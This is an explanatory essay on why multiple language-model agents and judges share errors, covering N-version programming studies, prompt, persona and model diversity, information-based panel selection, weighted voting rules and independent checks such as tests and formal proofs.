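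Different judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took the median verdict of three language models that had each read the whole rubric. The median was less accurate than the best single judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points. On 83 confident errors by another type of automated judge, the median gave the same wrong verdict every time. The paper also compares judging each item separately with judging the whole rubric at once, but that comparison changes what a judge reads, not whether the group votes on premises or on verdicts.

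No experiment appears to have compared the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures directly with language models. Researchers could do so with questions whose premises have known answers, such as whether a taxpayer meets two conditions in a statute. Each agent would judge both premises and give a verdict, and the researchers would combine the same responses in three ways:

- count the verdicts that the agents gave
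- work out the verdict that follows from each agent's own premises, then count those verdicts
- take a majority on each premise, then work out the verdict

A difference between the first two results would show that agents' verdicts don't always follow from their stated premises. A difference between the last two would come only from the order of voting, which Bovens and Rabinowicz analysed. The researchers should report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected conclusions separately. They could also plant a false document about one premise to see how each procedure performs when agents share an error.

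The researchers could use the same data to test whether the agents' reasons help to assess a unanimous verdict. They could take the questions on which all the agents gave the same verdict and compare accuracy when the agents accepted the same premises with accuracy when they rejected one another's. The earlier example of three agents that each blamed a different module belongs to the second group.

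Such an experiment would need either many thousands of questions or questions whose premises agents often misjudge, because the two procedures rarely give different verdicts when agents are accurate. If three independent agents are each 90% accurate on each of two premises, and each premise is true half the time, the verdicts differ on only about 1.2% of questions, which gives about 12 useful cases per thousand.

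## Attempts to make agents err differently

Engineers tried to make errors independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people or teams write the same program separately. A system then runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. Engineers hoped that separately written programs, unlike copies of one program, would not fail on the same inputs. The method was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Now that language models have made programs cheap to write, people have begun experimenting with it again, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

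### Separately written programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

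Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once. Even pairs with one program from each university had 1,773 joint failures in Knight and Leveson's records, compared with about 59 expected.

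About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, but the first also failed on all 37 of those.

The experiment used students and one small program, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other software. Voting among these programs was still useful. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that two-out-of-three votes were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

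Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how separately written programs come to fail together. The central idea is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

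If two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be only the first term. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and each program fails on a tricky input 10% of the time and never on any other. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. The two fail together on one input in ten thousand, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how much the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. A different method may change which inputs are hard, whereas adding another programmer of the same kind does not. If the second method had its own tricky 1% of inputs, with no overlap, the two programs would never fail together,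 which is better than if they failed independently.

Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used separately written software in several aircraft, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch such mistakes.

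### Temperature, prompts and personas

Sampling temperature, which sets how readily a language model picks less probable words, is the easiest setting to vary. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each word with the probability it calculated. At a temperature of 2, it first replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions in one word, and is right 70% of the time on question A and 30% of the time on question B. At a temperature of 2, these figures become 60% and 40%. The runs disagree more often, and their error correlation over the two questions falls from 0.16 to 0.04, but only because every vote is noisier. A majority vote over many runs still gets A right and B wrong.

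In Li and Hai's study, one-word votes from a single model were nearly identical even with randomness turned on. Temperature may vary the answers more when a model reasons at length, since an unusual early word can start a different argument. But every run still shares the same training, prompt and question, so temperature doesn't remove these common causes of error.

Changing the prompt helps if the prompt caused the error. Xu's judges gave far fewer one-sided verdicts once their instructions covered conflicting evidence and the verdicts they could choose from included it. Rewording the prompt helps much less with errors that come from the model itself. In Ding's audit, participants wrote their own prompts, yet on some questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who asked.

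A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a cautious doctor or a sceptical engineer. Personas change tone and emphasis, and they may draw out different knowledge, but a model playing both parts has still learned the same falsehoods. In Flechtner's pilot, giving agents the values of real people moved their first answers further apart. The questions were about policy and had no answer key, so the pilot couldn't show whether errors became less alike. A proper test would compare agents with personas against the same number without them and measure both accuracy and error correlation, because more varied answers are not enough, as the temperature example shows.

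Prompts that require different methods have better theoretical support than prompts that assign personas. Littlewood and Miller treat a method as a series of decisions and show that forcing different decisions makes different behaviour likely. For example, one agent might derive a probability with algebra while another estimates it by simulation. An algebraic slip would then affect only the first agent, though both could still misread the question.

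### Different inputs

Agents can also receive the same question in different forms. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question for each agent removes their order as a common cause of agreement. In Ding's audit, reordering the options often changed the majority answer.

Software engineers have also tried small changes to the input. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made the 27 programs fail. Depending on the fault, the program failed again anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A small change avoids a fault that depends on exact values, but not one that affects a whole region of inputs. Paraphrasing a question should similarly help with errors caused by a particular phrase, but not with errors caused by a model's false belief about the subject.

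An experiment in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) measured how much a language model's errors differed across three kinds of context. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 1,761 speakers as officials or members of the public from audio recordings of council meetings. It was given fixed examples, examples from the same meeting, or the clips just before and after the speaker's own.

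Only 24–30% of each version's errors were unique to it, compared with the 72–74% expected if the versions had erred independently. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The best version alone was right 86.7% of the time, and a majority vote of three independent versions of the same accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Changing the context therefore achieved roughly an eighth of the improvement expected from independence. The comparison is slightly too harsh because the people who supplied the answer key sometimes disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been correct labels.

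Changing from sound to text seems to have separated the errors more. For 593 of the speakers, the researchers gave the same model transcripts instead of recordings. The paper's accuracy figures imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| | Public speakers labelled as officials | Officials labelled as public | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way vote from audio | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| One vote from transcripts | 55 | 53 | 108 |

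The audio vote therefore avoided at least 44 of the 108 transcript errors. Noise explains part of the difference. On the noisiest quarter of recordings, audio was right 82.0% of the time and transcripts 73.3%, while on the cleanest quarter transcripts were slightly more accurate. Stronger transcription programs were available and might narrow the gap.

### Different models, and what diversity costs

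Using different base models removes errors peculiar to one model's training. Two studies, one by Kohli and one by Li and Hai, found that a model's company or family made little difference to how its errors correlated with those of other models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) found a larger difference when 12 models answered medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. The latent correlation between models' errors was about 0.7–0.8 within a family and 0.4–0.5 between families. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, it was about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6–0.7 between families. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, it averaged 0.90 over all pairs, so a mixed panel has little to gain on that task.

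A model whose errors are less correlated with those of the other models may also be less accurate. Li and Hai's formula for an infinite panel shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for lower correlation. The table uses correlations close to those on the medical questions.

| Panel | Accuracy of each agent | Latent correlation | Error of an infinite panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | 80% | 0.8 | 17.3% |
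| Several families | 80% | 0.45 | 10.5% |
| Several families | 75% | 0.45 | 15.7% |
| Several families | 70% | 0.45 | 21.7% |

The mixed panel does as well as the single-family panel when its members are about 74% accurate. Below that, the single-family panel does better despite its shared errors. A small panel gains less from diversity, so a smaller drop in accuracy is enough to cancel the gain.

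A well-known theorem appears to favour diversity more strongly than this. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a team drawn at random from a diverse population beat a team of that population's best individual performers. In their simulation, teams of ten agents search for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points. Each agent has three step sizes, such as 12, 4 and 13, and moves forward whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, another agent carries on from there.

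In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that neither the theorem nor the simulation supports the slogan "diversity trumps ability". The theorem assumes that every agent sometimes gets stuck, that some other agent can always make progress from there, and that copies of one agent do no better than the original. The random team is large enough to include every kind of agent, so it always succeeds. The team of best agents comes from an even larger pool and consists entirely of copies of the single best one, so it sometimes fails. Once Thompson corrects an error in the theorem, its conclusion does little more than restate these assumptions.

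Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure. These teams always did worse than the median random team, so diversity alone does not explain the random teams' success. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* likewise found that these models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability, though diversity may sometimes do so.

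Thompson objects that people, unlike algorithms, are not exact copies of one another. This objection is weaker for AI agents, which often are copies, and the theorem is right that if an agent always gets stuck at some point, its copies will too. But the theorem also assumes that agents recognise an improvement as soon as one of them finds it. Agents on most AI panels can't do this, so the one agent with the right answer may be outvoted. The theorem fits best when each proposed answer can be tested, for example by running the programs that agents write.

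### Choosing members by the information they add

Turkmen and colleagues balance accuracy against diversity by building a panel one model at a time. At each step, they add the model whose vote adds the most information about the right answer, given the votes already on the panel. They measure this with mutual information, the average amount by which the votes reduce uncertainty about the answer. A yes-or-no question with even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty.

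Always avoiding correlated errors can mean rejecting a useful agent. Suppose agent A is right 80% of the time, so its vote provides 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer, and agent B is right 60% of the time. If the two err independently, adding B raises the total to 0.30 bits. If B is instead wrong on every question that A gets wrong, as well as on some others, their errors have a correlation of 0.61, yet the total rises to 0.35 bits. A is then certainly right when the two disagree, and their shared answer is right 75% of the time when they agree. B never changes the panel's verdict, so accuracy stays at 80%, but comparing the votes shows that only the verdicts on which they agree need checking.

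Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. They compared three methods of choosing five models for the medical questions, each starting with GPT-5-chat. They used 80% of the questions to learn how to interpret each pattern of votes and tested the panels on the rest.

| Rule | Other members | Panel error |
|---|---|---|
| Most added information | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.3% |
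| Highest accuracy | Three more OpenAI models and Qwen3-235B | 17.0% |
| Least overlap in votes | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 17.3% |

GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time in a typical run. The panel of the most accurate models was therefore no more accurate than GPT-5-chat alone, and choosing models only for diversity brought in some that were just 66–67% accurate. Choosing models for the information they added improved accuracy by only 0.6 points and took five times as many queries.

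On MMLU, six models chosen for their information had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for six chosen by accuracy and about 15% for GPT-4.1 alone. Using all 13 models raised the error rate to 17.1%, partly because 13 yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns and the method had only 8,000 questions from which to learn what each pattern meant. Turkmen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues (not the group that compared leaderboard errors), in which coordinating several agents helped little or even hurt performance once a single agent was more than about 45% accurate.

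### Predicting which models will fail together

Choosing a panel this way takes thousands of questions with known answers, so it would be useful to predict joint failures without them. Facts about how models were made are weak predictors, since models from the same developer shared only slightly more errors on the leaderboards than models from different developers.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses what the models write instead. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then measured how well a compression program could shorten pairs of responses. Compression exploits repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. If each text shrinks to 100 bytes alone and the two shrink to 150 together, the distance between them is (150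 − 100)/100 = 0.5. If the pair shrinks only to 190, the distance is 0.9.

Some of this distance reflects how often each model uses particular characters. To remove this effect, the researchers scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, measured the distances again and kept only what the scrambled texts did not explain. They compared the remaining distance with the models' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. More distant models shared fewer errors, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared error averaged 0.167 for the closest pairs and 0.086 for the most distant.

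In the same comparison, differences in meaning did not predict shared error, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose responses were most alike in meaning and 0.139 for the least alike. Two models that express different ideas in response to an open-ended request may therefore be as likely to make the same mistake on an exam as two that express similar ideas.

A correlation of −0.216 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the measure isn't enough to show that any particular pair is safe to combine. The correlation also depends on the correction for characters; without it, the relationship was weakly positive. Nobody has yet tested whether panels of distant models are more accurate.

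### Different training

Training models differently could remove causes of shared errors that prompts can't, such as a falsehood in the text all the models learned from. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. For example, Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers seemed more alike after instruction training. A direct test would train copies of one model on separate collections of text and compare their errors at equal accuracy.

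Correcting models can also make their remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce diversity. Suppose two programs fail on the same 1% of inputs, and each also fails alone on another 1%. If testing removes only the separate faults, each program's failure rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the share of its failures that coincide with the other's rises from half to all. The two programs still fail together on 1% of inputs, so the higher correlation has done no harm.

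Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch unusual faults more easily than common ones. Something similar could explain why more accurate language models share more of their errors. If so, a developer who wanted a diverse panel would have to target the shared errors directly, because ordinary training would mostly remove the unusual ones.

### Rules that use the agents' records

A panel's designer can also leave the agents as they are and count their votes differently, though this helped little in Kohli's tests. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive rules from the agents' accuracy and from how often they agree. If agents err independently given the truth, the best weight for one with accuracy *x* on questions with *K* options is

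$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

For example, if one agent is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, then with two options the first has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so the first agent's answer always wins. With six options, the weights are 3.81 and 2.01, and the two weaker agents win if they agree, because they would seldom pick the same one of five wrong answers by chance.

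These weights require known accuracies, and Ai and colleagues estimate them without an answer key. If two agents err independently on yes-or-no questions, the chance that they agree is

$$x_1x_2 + (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$$

For three agents, the rates at which each pair agrees are enough to work out all three accuracies, provided each agent does better than chance. For instance, agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%.

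This calculation overestimates accuracy when agents share errors, because it counts their agreement on misleading questions as a sign of competence. In the earlier example, agents were 90% accurate on fair questions and 10% accurate on misleading ones, for an average of 82%. Any two of them agreed on 82% of the questions of each kind, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 90%.

Another of their rules uses the agents' past agreement to predict how they will vote. For each answer, it compares the actual number of votes with the number it would predict if every agent had voted the other way, then picks the answer that most exceeds its prediction. Ai and colleagues illustrate the rule with four agents, two that are always right and two that answer by coin toss. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The right answer then has two votes against a prediction of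 1.67, and the wrong answer has two against 2.33, so the rule picks the right one. A plain vote that breaks ties at random is right only seven times in eight.

In effect, the rule gives extra credit to agents that usually agree with each other, but records of agreement can't distinguish two experts from two copies of one guesser. If the first two agents were copies that always made the same random guess, they would agree with each other every time and with the others half the time, just as the two experts did. The rule would favour them in a tie and be right only half the time.

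Ai and colleagues tested their methods on choosing the better of two responses (UltraFeedback), on MMLU, and on predicting which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN). They used a panel of four models and a larger panel that added a weaker model from each of the same four families.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote of four | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
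| Weighted vote of four | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |
| Plain vote of eight | 70.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Weighted vote of eight | 72.4% | 88.5% | 85.1% |

Weighting improved on a plain vote every time. It also recovered some of the accuracy lost by adding weaker models, but the panels of four were still more accurate than the panels of eight. On MMLU, one query to the best model beat every panel, although a user without an answer key might not know which model that was.

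On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. The right answer could get at most two votes on these questions, so a plain vote could be right only by winning a tie. Weighting helps by breaking these ties in favour of the better models. It cannot help when all four models give the same wrong answer, because any rule that chooses among their answers must return that one.

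### Checks that fail for other reasons

Aircraft carry several instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles, a design approach Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. A fault that affects one kind of instrument may not affect another, whereas a second copy of the same instrument may fail in the same way. For AI agents, the equivalent is a check whose result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

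Such a check can raise the odds that an answer is right further than more votes can. In the example with misleading questions, the odds that a unanimous answer is right never exceed 9 to 1, however many agents agree. If a test passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, whether or not the question is misleading, passing it raises the odds to 90 to 1, or about a 99% chance of being right. If the test shares the agents' misunderstanding and passes half of the answers that are wrong for that reason, the odds rise only to about 18 to 1, or 95%. The value of a check depends on how likely it is to fail at the same time as the thing it checks, as Littlewood and colleagues put it for software.

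| Check | Shared error it can expose | How it can miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Code that looks right but gives wrong outputs | The tests contain the same misreading or omit the inputs that matter |
| Measuring something | A false belief about the object | The instrument is faulty or measures the wrong quantity |
| Retrieving separate sources | A falsehood from training or from one document | The sources all copied the same original |
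| Checking a formal proof | An invalid step that every agent accepted | The formal statement differs from the question |

Passing random tests is strong evidence that a program has no frequent errors, but weak evidence that it has no rare ones. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 200 random tests only 13% of the time, so a flawless program is about 7.5 times as likely to pass them. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes 82% of the time, and a flawless program is only 1.2 times as likely to pass. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues report that the protection software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor completed such a test.

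Tests also need a reliable source of expected outputs. Knight and Leveson criticise earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, because those experiments would have missed a fault common to both. The same problem arises if one model writes both a program and its tests. The program and the tests may make the same mistake about the 180-degree case, and the program will then pass.

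Retrieval helps when the agents read independently researched sources. Three agents that read three news sites may still depend on one agency report, so tracing each claim to its origin is better than counting the sites. A measurement can settle a factual question more directly. If all the agents say a bridge is 40 metres long, measuring it gives better evidence than asking another hundred agents, because the measurement could easily show a different length.

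Formal proof checking is the strictest of these checks. The agent writes a proof in a language that lets a program verify every step, and an invalid step fails no matter how many agents find it convincing. But the program doesn't verify that the theorem is the one the user wanted. Suppose the task is to prove that a piece of software sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. Software that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, and the proof would pass. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original request, and agents that misread the request in the same way won't notice the mismatch.

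A check is also more useful if the system can respond safely when the check fails. In a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which Littlewood and colleagues describe, a system tested one program's output and switched to a second program if the test failed. This masked about 70% of the first program's failures. Swedish State Railways instead ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. This stopped the trains without anyone having to know which program was right, but the check would not have turned the lights red if both programs had made the same error.
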